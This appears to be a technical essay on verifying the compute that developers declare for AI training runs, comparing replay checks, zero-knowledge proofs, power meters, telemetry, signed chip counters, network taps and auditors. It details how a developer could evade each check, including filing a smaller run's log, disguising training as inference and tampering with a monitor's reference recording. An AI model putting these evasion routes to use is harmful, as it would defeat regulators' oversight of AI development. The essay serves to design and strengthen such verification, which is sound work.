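None of the statistical detectors in the study could reliably tell fabricated runs from honest ones. They rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The statistics were better at exposing tampering that affects every step. Reversing a share s of the gradients shrinks one measure of their consistency to (1 − 2s)² of its normal value, which is 16% when s is 0.3. But the trainer reports these statistics itself and could copy them from a separate honest run. A regulator that asked only for training curves and judged whether they looked normal could be deceived in the same way.

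### How many segments to replay

The middle column of the table comes from a short calculation. If the trainer fabricated a share s of the segments, each random draw lands on a genuine one with probability at most 1 − s. A run passes only if all k draws land on genuine segments, so

P(pass) ≤ (1 − s)^k.

If a tenth of the run is fabricated, the probability that ten draws all miss the fabricated segments is 0.9^10, or 35%. To push this below 5%, the number of draws k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4. The verifier therefore draws 29 segments, which lowers the probability to 0.9^29, or 4.7%. Replaying 29 segments takes between one and four seconds on these small networks.

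The formula assumes that a fabricated segment always fails when the verifier checks it. In the test, 22 of the 45 cat-and-dog runs in which a tenth of the training was fabricated still passed (the 49% in the table). In 21 of them, all ten draws missed the fabricated part. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which the trainer had stopped after computing 35 of the 50 steps. That segment passed because its error was 0.58 and that verifier's tolerance was a loose 0.65.

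The number of draws depends on the share fabricated and not on the length of the run, so the same formula would apply to a frontier model. Suppose the developer with the false entry trained on 20 million tokens at a time. Each step then took about 1.6 × 10^19 operations, and the run took a million steps. To keep the chance of passing below 5%, the regulator would have to replay:

| Share fabricated | Segments of 50 steps | Operations to replay them |
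|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| 1% | 299 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

The second row already takes more computation than 10^23 operations, the threshold for the hypothetical register. The first row would usually be enough to check a compute figure, because fabricating 1% of the steps changes the total by only 1%. Small shares of altered steps matter more to someone looking for a hidden flaw planted in the model. In SciCheck's tests, a verifier drawing ten segments would have had only a 1.5–12% chance of finding a single altered one.

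### What SciCheck leaves open

SciCheck's largest networks had about 500,000 weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has roughly 800,000 times as many. Verifying a run also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trained its own reference model; the replay took under 1.5 seconds. A regulator couldn't afford a second frontier run for every entry, so it would have to drop the statistical check and find another way to set the tolerance.

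Nguyen and colleagues didn't implement the ledger, and their software drew the segments at the start of each run. They also didn't test against logs forged to pass replay, like those used to attack Proof-of-Learning.

If the verifier has promised a fixed number of draws, it has to keep them hidden until the trainer has committed the whole run. A trainer that sees the draws epoch by epoch and knows there will be ten can safely fabricate the rest of the run after the tenth. But keeping the draws secret until the end means the trainer can't delete anything in the meantime, which loses the saving in storage. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the trainer can't use the draws in one epoch to predict those in the next.

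For a register, the most serious gap is that SciCheck doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model. A developer could file an accurate log of a run with 8 × 10^24 operations and release a model from a different run that used twice as many. The verifier can close this gap simply by comparing hashes to confirm that each segment ends where the next one starts and that the last one ends at the released model.

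Even a continuous log can start too late. The developer could train for 500,000 steps, call the result its random starting weights and log only the remaining 500,000. Every logged step would replay correctly, and the logged total would be 8 × 10^24. An inspector with access to the first saved copy could catch this by testing it on some text, because a model with random weights predicts the next word no better than chance. The regulator could also supply the random seed from which the developer generates the starting weights.

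*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that gives the verifier the full starting state and records every update, not just occasional checkpoints, in a signed append-only chain. To keep the record small, the system multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table and hashes the result. A dishonest change either changes this hash or has to alter so many weights that an occasional replay is likely to find it. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

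That low overhead depends on a program that runs on the trainer's computer and signs the records. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for one of their uses, a public leaderboard of research models. A regulator shouldn't rely on it for a frontier developer, which would have skilled engineers, months to study the program and possibly a large fine to avoid.

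### Can a training run be repeated exactly?

If a replay gave bit-for-bit identical weights, the verifier could compare two hashes and wouldn't need the tolerance or a reference run. However, Allen and colleagues write in their survey that randomness in most training makes it infeasible, "even in principle", to verify a model's weights against the process that produced them.

Part of the difficulty comes from rounding. A chip that kept only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would do the same. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still changes the last ones. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary.

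The best evidence against the survey's claim is a language model with 1.6 billion weights, which the company Gensyn trained so that anyone can replay any step and get identical bits. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe it in *OPEN-1B*. They call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible if it also does so on different hardware. Their software fixes the order of every sum, makes all chips round in the same places and treat extremely small numbers alike, and calculates each random number from a seed and a position. It also supplies the data in the same order however many chips take part. An auditor can therefore check a step from a large cluster on a single GPU or an ordinary processor. Nobody could replay the whole run that way, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps.

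OPEN-1B shows that exact replay is possible with the RepOps library, which Allen and colleagues describe elsewhere in their survey. Their objection is still fair for runs trained without such software. The practical question is how much speed a developer would have to give up to use it.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) measured how much determinism slows the training of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 chips. The slowdown was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192, and most of it came from attention. *DASH* (2026) reports that a deterministic mode can cut the speed of attention by up to 37.9%, and describes a way to schedule the work that makes the slowest part up to 1.28 times faster. It also says that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry because it helps engineers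 find out why a run went wrong. Some developers may therefore already accept slower training for their own reasons.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the verifier also has to reproduce the model's own attempts. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that made a model's answers identical across 1,000 repeated runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. A later version reduced the loss to about 34%, and its developers extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem, not a fundamental limit.

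These measurements don't establish how much deterministic training would slow a frontier run. Large runs also split single matrix calculations across several chips, and in Peigné and colleagues' tests, the deterministic settings for combining large results reduced the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%. They expect most of the resulting delay to overlap with other computation, but haven't yet confirmed this in a full training run.

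Faulty hardware would also make some honestly recorded steps fail the check. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours according to Peigné and colleagues. The developer with the false entry used 8,000 chips for 58 days, or 11 million chip-hours, so it could expect about 110 to 1,100 such errors. If each affects a different step, a replay of 1,450 steps would include 0.2 to 1.6 affected steps on average. The regulator couldn't treat every mismatch as fraud, and a dishonest developer might try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults.

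If a developer and an inspector get different results, they can at least find where they diverged. They compare hashes at the midpoint of the stretch, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. Allen and colleagues describe this method for settling disputes about computations done outside a blockchain. For 1,000 steps it takes about ten comparisons, leaving only one step to examine. But the method works only if honest replays agree exactly, so the developer has to choose deterministic software before the run starts.

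### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

An inspector who replays a segment needs the weights, the data and the training procedure, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could protect them. It is a short file that lets the inspector verify a statement about hidden data without seeing the data or repeating the computation.

A proof has to establish the specific claim being checked. An accepted proof in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) shows the value of an objective, such as the model's prediction error, for the committed weights on given text. This would help show that a developer has a well-trained model, but not whether training took 8 × 10^24 or 1.6 × 10^25 operations, because different amounts of computation can lead to the same prediction error.

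Proving the training process itself has so far been far too expensive. Peigné and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that it would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training. Most existing systems also convert the model's numbers into a simpler format first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Peigné and colleagues propose to avoid both problems by checking small samples of the original arithmetic. Their design has four stages:

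1. Before the run, the developer publishes a hash that covers a private description of the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. It then carries out one step on data the auditor picks at random, and proves that the step follows the description.
2. During the run, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. The developer publishes these hashes as a chain.
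3. Meanwhile, a device on the network hashes the traffic between the machines, which gives the auditor a record to compare with the developer's.
4. After the run, the auditor signs the end of the chain and reveals a random seed that it committed to before training began. The seed determines which steps to check. The developer repeats them and proves that the results match both sets of hashes.

The auditor fixes the seed in advance but reveals it last, so the developer can't tell which steps are safe to fake, and the auditor can't later change which steps are checked.

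The sampling follows the same formula as SciCheck's, but at two levels. Within a step, the proof checks 4,605 entries of a large table of results. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. Across the run, the auditor might check 1,000 steps. If 1% of the steps are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. But if only one step in a million is wrong, the auditor has just a 0.1% chance of picking it.

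For a register, the most useful part is a running total of operations. Before the run, the developer commits to a maximum. The proof for each step adds that step's operations to the total and fails if the total exceeds the maximum. The developer with the false entry would commit to 8 × 10^24 operations and reach that limit after 500,000 steps, halfway through its run.

It could then try to hide the other half. If it used a larger model than it declared, the weights wouldn't match the committed description. If it trained on twice as much data as it committed to, half of the steps would use data from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would find at least one of those steps with a probability of 1 − 2^−7, or 99.2%. If it left 500,000 steps out of the chain, random checks couldn't select them, but the network device would have recorded a million rounds of communication when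 the chain contained only half a million. Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

The design doesn't yet prove that the starting weights were random. The auditor never sees these weights, so it can't test the model by giving it text, as an ordinary inspector could. Peigné and colleagues mention a proof of where the weights came from as a possible upgrade, but haven't worked out the details.

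### Estimated costs and missing pieces

Peigné and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the training deterministic, a cost they extrapolate from their test on the much smaller Llama model. Hashing the intermediate results would add another 0.5% to 1.5%, if they can write more efficient software than they tested. A broad set of challenges would cost about $326,000. Proving one complete step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours. All these figures are estimates because nobody has built the whole system.

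Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would be mid-2029 if counted from June 2026. They compare this with six to ten years for special-purpose chips. The schedule depends on solving most of a list of 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to change the weights. They report that, as of June 2026, nobody had done this for a complete language model using the number formats of real chips. Their first target is a model with a million weights, and a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

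The design covers only the pre-training of dense models. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, and traffic between chips inside the same machine. Peigné and colleagues regard these as extensions and argue that pre-training is the right place to start because every later model depends on it. But mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are now common at the frontier, so the first working version would miss part or all of many runs that a register should contain.

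Storage is also a problem, because keeping a copy of a model with 133 billion weights from each of a million steps would take 266 petabytes. Peigné and colleagues propose that the developer keep only the most recent copies, perhaps 100, and recompute older ones from occasional checkpoints. If the developer can't produce the copy from a step the auditor selects, it fails the check.

### Consistent records of the wrong computation

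Replay and zero-knowledge proofs test whether a developer's records are consistent with each other and with the rules of training. Peigné and colleagues warn that a developer who produces all the commitments could fabricate a consistent set for "phantom computations". For example, a proof about one layer of the model assumes that the hash of that layer's input is genuine. A developer could invent an input, calculate the correct output from it and prove that the two match, even though the layer never processed that input during training. Checking more layers and steps makes this harder, but all the evidence still comes from the developer.

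A developer could also present a genuine record of the wrong run. Suppose it trains a large model on 8,000 chips for 58 days but files the log of a smaller run that took 10^24 operations. The developer could complete the smaller run first, in less than four days on the same chips, then file its hashes gradually over the 58 days. Every segment would replay correctly and every proof would be valid, because the smaller run did take place. The regulator could detect the substitution by comparing the large model's weights with the end of the log, but not if the developer keeps the model inside the company.

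Drawing more segments wouldn't help. In the formula, s is the share of the recorded run that the developer fabricated. Here s is zero, so the log passes with probability (1 − 0)^k = 1 for any k. An honest developer's log also passes with probability 1, and an undeclared run has no log to draw from.

The network device in Peigné and colleagues' design could expose the large run, because it would record 58 days of heavy traffic that a four-day run couldn't produce. But it records traffic only on the connections it monitors. If the developer trained the large model in another data centre, the device would record the smaller run accurately and detect nothing wrong.

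## Measurement by someone other than the developer

To catch a developer that trains a large model while filing the log of a smaller run, the regulator needs an independent measurement, meaning an observation of the computation by an instrument or person the developer doesn't control. Three questions help to decide whether a measurement qualifies:

1. Who owns the instrument? The owner chooses the device, calibrates it and holds the key that signs its readings.
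2. Who can reach it? Anyone with access to the cable, the software or the lock can change what the instrument records.
3. Who checks that it covers all the machines? An accurate meter in one building records nothing about the building next door.

A utilisation figure from the developer's dashboard meets none of the three criteria. An electricity meter does better because the electricity company owns and seals it, but someone still has to check for a private generator or a second site. AIBoMGen, a platform that trains its customers' models and signs the records itself, is independent of those customers but not of its operator.

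### Power meters

Inspectors can clamp a meter around a supply cable in an existing data centre. Every operation uses energy, so the metered electricity should give an upper limit on the number of operations, but that limit is hard to calculate because the energy per operation varies.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation even a perfect meter would fail to rule out. The total energy is

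E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀,

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ the energy each kind uses per operation, and E₀ the overhead, such as idle power and cooling. The regulator has the total and the declaration, but only a range for everything else. On an Nvidia A100 chip, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A developer can therefore run its declared work cheaply, let the regulator assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. The most it can hide this way is

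C₂ = [(r₁ highest − r₁ lowest) × C₁ + range of E₀] / r₂ lowest,

as long as the chips have time to do it.

In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. This is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues designed to hide work from the meter still hid at least 0.41 times the chip's full-speed capacity. The upper limit fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the regulator rerun the declared work.

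In the false entry, the declared and undeclared work each use 20% of the chips' capacity. With the A100's figures, the formula allows undeclared work to use up to about 46% at that level of declared use, even if it also uses 16-bit numbers, so a power meter alone wouldn't show that the entry is false. At the strictest limit it would, because at most about 2.4 × 10^24 undeclared operations could go undetected, and the developer left out 8 × 10^24.

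Power readings are better at identifying the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads, five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished between training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Training stands out because the current dips briefly at the end of each step, when the chip updates the weights and is limited by memory speed.

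Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small weight updates into long stretches of inference. The software caught it 48–88% of the time when it had no earlier examples of that disguise, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule that looked for the dip. The disguises they tested slowed training by 28–69%.

In the test on another H200 described earlier, Kimpson gave the software no examples of training. It learned what the current looked like during declared work and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of hidden training and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 8,000 chips with a probe each would produce about 900 false alarms an hour, so a regulator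 would have to look for alarms on many chips at once.

A single meter on a building's power supply would be much cheaper than thousands of probes. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Only extreme variation in the work per step could hide a run, and the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

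These numbers are promising, but nobody has yet reproduced them at a real data centre. They are also more relevant to a run mislabelled as inference than to the false entry, because the developer who made that entry openly declared its run as training.

### Readings from the chips themselves

GPUs already report their temperature, power, clock speed and memory use, readings known as telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine of these readings, taken once a second on nine types of GPU. The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

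The result assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings. This assumption is reasonable when a developer rents chips, because the cloud company controls the machine that runs the developer's software and can take the readings itself. A developer that owns its chips could send the regulator invented readings, or replay old ones.

Under one proposal, publicly funded computing centres would start by publishing telemetry from known training runs in an open observatory, so that researchers could test their methods on large clusters. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 GPUs and has already been used to train an open model, could go first. This would help with the shortage of tests at realistic scale, but the operators who volunteered would be the ones nobody suspects.

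A signed counter would support the register's compute field more directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each chip has its own secret key. A meter inside the chip records clock cycles or another sign of activity, and a security module signs the total. The regulator, who already has the matching public key, can confirm which chip produced the reading.

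In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative, and places secure counters among those that still need research. Nvidia's H100 already counts floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging rather than to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms on chips, and another four years before enough data centres have them.

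The total on such a counter would not match the register's figure exactly. Engineers often save memory by calculating some intermediate results twice, which can add about a third to the operations given by the formula 6 × P × D. But a counter on the developer's 8,000 chips would show at least 1.6 × 10^25 operations, twice the declared figure. Repeated calculations couldn't explain so large a gap.

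Counters don't record what the operations were for. A trusted execution environment could help, because it is a part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran, and could in principle confirm which data the program used. Ansari rates this as needing research too. Attackers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an early version, and the GPU version on the H100 didn't cover work spread across several chips, according to an earlier study that Ansari relies on. Nvidia had said its next generation would, so the multi-chip limit may already be out of date.

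Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, combined many of these ideas. As Ansari describes it, firmware on each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the weights, hash it, and store the hash or send it to a server the inspectors trusted. Inspectors would then check that the logs from a sample of chips matched the declared training. Zero-knowledge proofs were too slow for this, so Shavit suggested that both sides choose a neutral cluster for the checks. The weak point was that inspectors had to trust the firmware on the developer's chips to write the log.

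### Inspectors on site

Inspectors can confirm the chip and site fields by visiting the data centre and counting the chips. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but it takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous. Between visits, response times could confirm that the chips haven't moved. Ansari cites an estimate that the several dozen servers needed would cost less than $1 million over several years.

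Inspectors at the developer's data centre would find the declared 8,000 chips, but they could not tell by looking how many operations the chips had performed. They would be more useful for checking the measuring instruments, for example by tracing the cables to make sure that none bypasses the meter.

### Network taps without trusted chips

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how two rival states could check each other's data centres. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and nobody has built the system yet. The system's main instrument is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable and is already used by stock exchanges and telecoms companies. Taps would cover every link between a group of AI servers and the outside world.

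1. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets, without interpreting it, and sends out only the hashes.
2. A splitter divides the outgoing optical fibre, so the developer and the inspector receive the same hashes. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
3. The developer keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.
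4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The developer loads the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own building.
5. At least three computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party, compare the traffic with the hashes and re-execute the work.
6. If all three agree, they release a short verdict in a format that both sides have approved.

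Only the hashes and the verdict leave the building. The developer doesn't send out the weights, the training data or customers' messages, even in encrypted form. If it can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the re-execution gives a different result, or the three computers disagree, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a fault.

Cankaya doesn't expect rivals to build a complex chip that both would trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could hide a malicious change in the chemical treatment of the silicon, where even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's system, each side therefore trusts only its own computers, and the parts that both must trust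 are simple enough to examine, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres.

Untrusted AI chips can still do the heavy calculation in step 5. A small, trusted device gives them the inputs but not the answer the developer claimed, so a dishonest chip can't copy it. The device then compares the chips' result with the claimed answer.

The system needs guards or cameras, random inspections of the equipment, and shielding against hidden radio signals. It also needs an inventory of chips, because it doesn't cover data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

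The most serious gap for a register of training runs is that the standard version suits inference better than training. During training, most of the traffic passes between the chips, so the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or go on the much faster links inside it. Cankaya lists as an open question whether passive splitters can work at those speeds under realistic conditions. The network device in Peigné and colleagues' zero-knowledge protocol would also have to handle fast links.

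The table compares the instruments. The ratings of readiness follow Ansari where possible, but that list of 20 mechanisms doesn't include network taps.

| Instrument | Register fields it supports | Results in tests | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter or current probe | Type of work; a loose limit on compute | 97% accuracy on one chip; at least 96% of undisguised runs in a simulated data centre | Ready for rough detection; identifying AI work needs more development |
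| Chip telemetry | Type of work | 98.2% accuracy; 43–87% on the hardest disguises | Ready where the operator cooperates |
| Signed counter | Compute, chips | No working prototype of a secure version | Needs research |
| Trusted execution environment | Data, type of work, possibly compute | Works for single chips; attackers have broken some versions | Needs research |
| Inspectors | Chips, site | Long experience in nuclear safeguards | Ready |
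| Network taps with re-execution | Compute, data, type of work | No test of the whole system | Ordinary taps are on sale; a version for rivals is still a draft |

### Would rivals accept a signed chip?

Opinions differ on whether hardware attestation could support an agreement between hostile states. O'Gara and colleagues think signed measurements could be particularly valuable between commercial or geopolitical competitors, though they acknowledge that the chips might have to withstand tampering by a state. Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show whether somebody has opened a container, and Ansari thinks tamper-evident hardware could meet the same standard. For international agreements, Ansari favours a separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure, but rates the mechanisms a treaty would need most as the least developed.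 Cankaya recommends that researchers strongly deprioritise work on complex chips that two rivals could both trust.

The comparison with seals applies only to tampering after inspectors attach them, not to flaws the manufacturer built in. If American inspectors visited a Chinese data centre full of Chinese chips, an unbroken seal wouldn't reassure them that the counters were accurate. China, in turn, would worry that an American-made counter might send other data to the United States along with the count. Cankaya's argument is stronger here because it addresses both concerns.

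Measurement is easier for a national register. Most developers buy their chips from another company, which has little reason to falsify a counter for one customer, so a signed reading would be good evidence once secure counters exist. The exception is a developer that designs its own chips, as Google does. Rivals could still use signed counters as an extra layer, since a cheat would then have to defeat both the taps and the counters.

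### How a reading enters the ledger

A regulator that adopted these instruments would have to connect them to the register. Each reading could contain the instrument's number, a sequence number, the period it covers, and the measurement or its hash. The instrument would chain the readings with hashes and sign each link. Once a day, the regulator would add the latest link to the ledger. Over the developer's 58-day run, an instrument that reported every minute would produce 83,520 readings, but the ledger would need only 58 links of 32 bytes each.

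Regular readings also help show whether the record is complete. If an instrument has to report every minute and someone unplugs it for an hour, 60 readings will be missing. The inspectors would still have to rule out an ordinary power cut. In Cankaya's design, the tap doesn't attach times to its hashes, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Instead, the developer and the inspector record when each hash arrives.

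Next, the regulator compares the readings with the developer's entry. Suppose the inspectors have tapped the links between the 8,000 chips. The run took a million steps with 20 million tokens each. The developer has to account for only half of those tokens to support its figure of 8 × 10^24 operations.

A developer could leave out half of the training steps and label their traffic in the manifest as something else, such as network tests. Each random check would then have an even chance of landing on a mislabelled step, so the chance that ten checks all miss is about 0.1%. When a check lands on one, the developer must either produce traffic that reveals an undeclared training step or fail to produce it.

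The developer could instead declare all million steps but claim that each used 10 million tokens. Re-executing a single step would give a result that doesn't match the recorded traffic. In either case, the regulator catches the false entry at this stage. Once the inspectors have confirmed the number of steps and their size, the formula 6 × P × D gives the true figure, 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

The regulator would then file an amendment with that figure, label it "measured independently" and link it to the inspectors' verdict. The original entry would stay on the ledger, including the developer's signed figure of 8 × 10^24.

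### Who looks after the instrument

The amendment is only as reliable as the taps and the people responsible for them, so the oracle problem now applies to the instrument instead of the developer's form. If somebody had moved a tap to the wrong cable, the tap would have signed and chained an accurate record of the wrong traffic, and the ledger's checks would have accepted it.

Kimpson showed that a small amount of interference can make the power monitor miss disguised training. The monitor needs a reference recording of declared work, which the inspectors make on the operator's own chip, and one part of that recording sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of this part, the monitor completely missed one of the disguised training runs. It raised no extra alarms on declared work and still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so an inspector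 who tested it with an obvious example would have concluded that it worked. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several days, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

The inspectors can also have a reason to report what the developer wants. The best evidence on this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and 473 plants. About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements,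 and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

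Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the main comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much from the repeat measurements. It does show that auditors with suitable instruments can produce false reports when their client wants them. A developer just above 10^25 operations would want a falsely low figure, as would a plant just above its emissions limit. Outside audits of compute allocation carry the same risk if the companies choose and pay the auditors.

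A register could use the same arrangement in full. Developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a random share of the measurements. If the second team repeated one in five, it would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of an auditor's ten falsified readings. Random assignment would probably work less well than it did in Gujarat, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and few people are qualified to inspect them. Auditors could expect to meet the same developers again, and some might hope to work for one. The regulator might therefore have to bar them from such jobs for a few years, and pay them enough to accept that condition.
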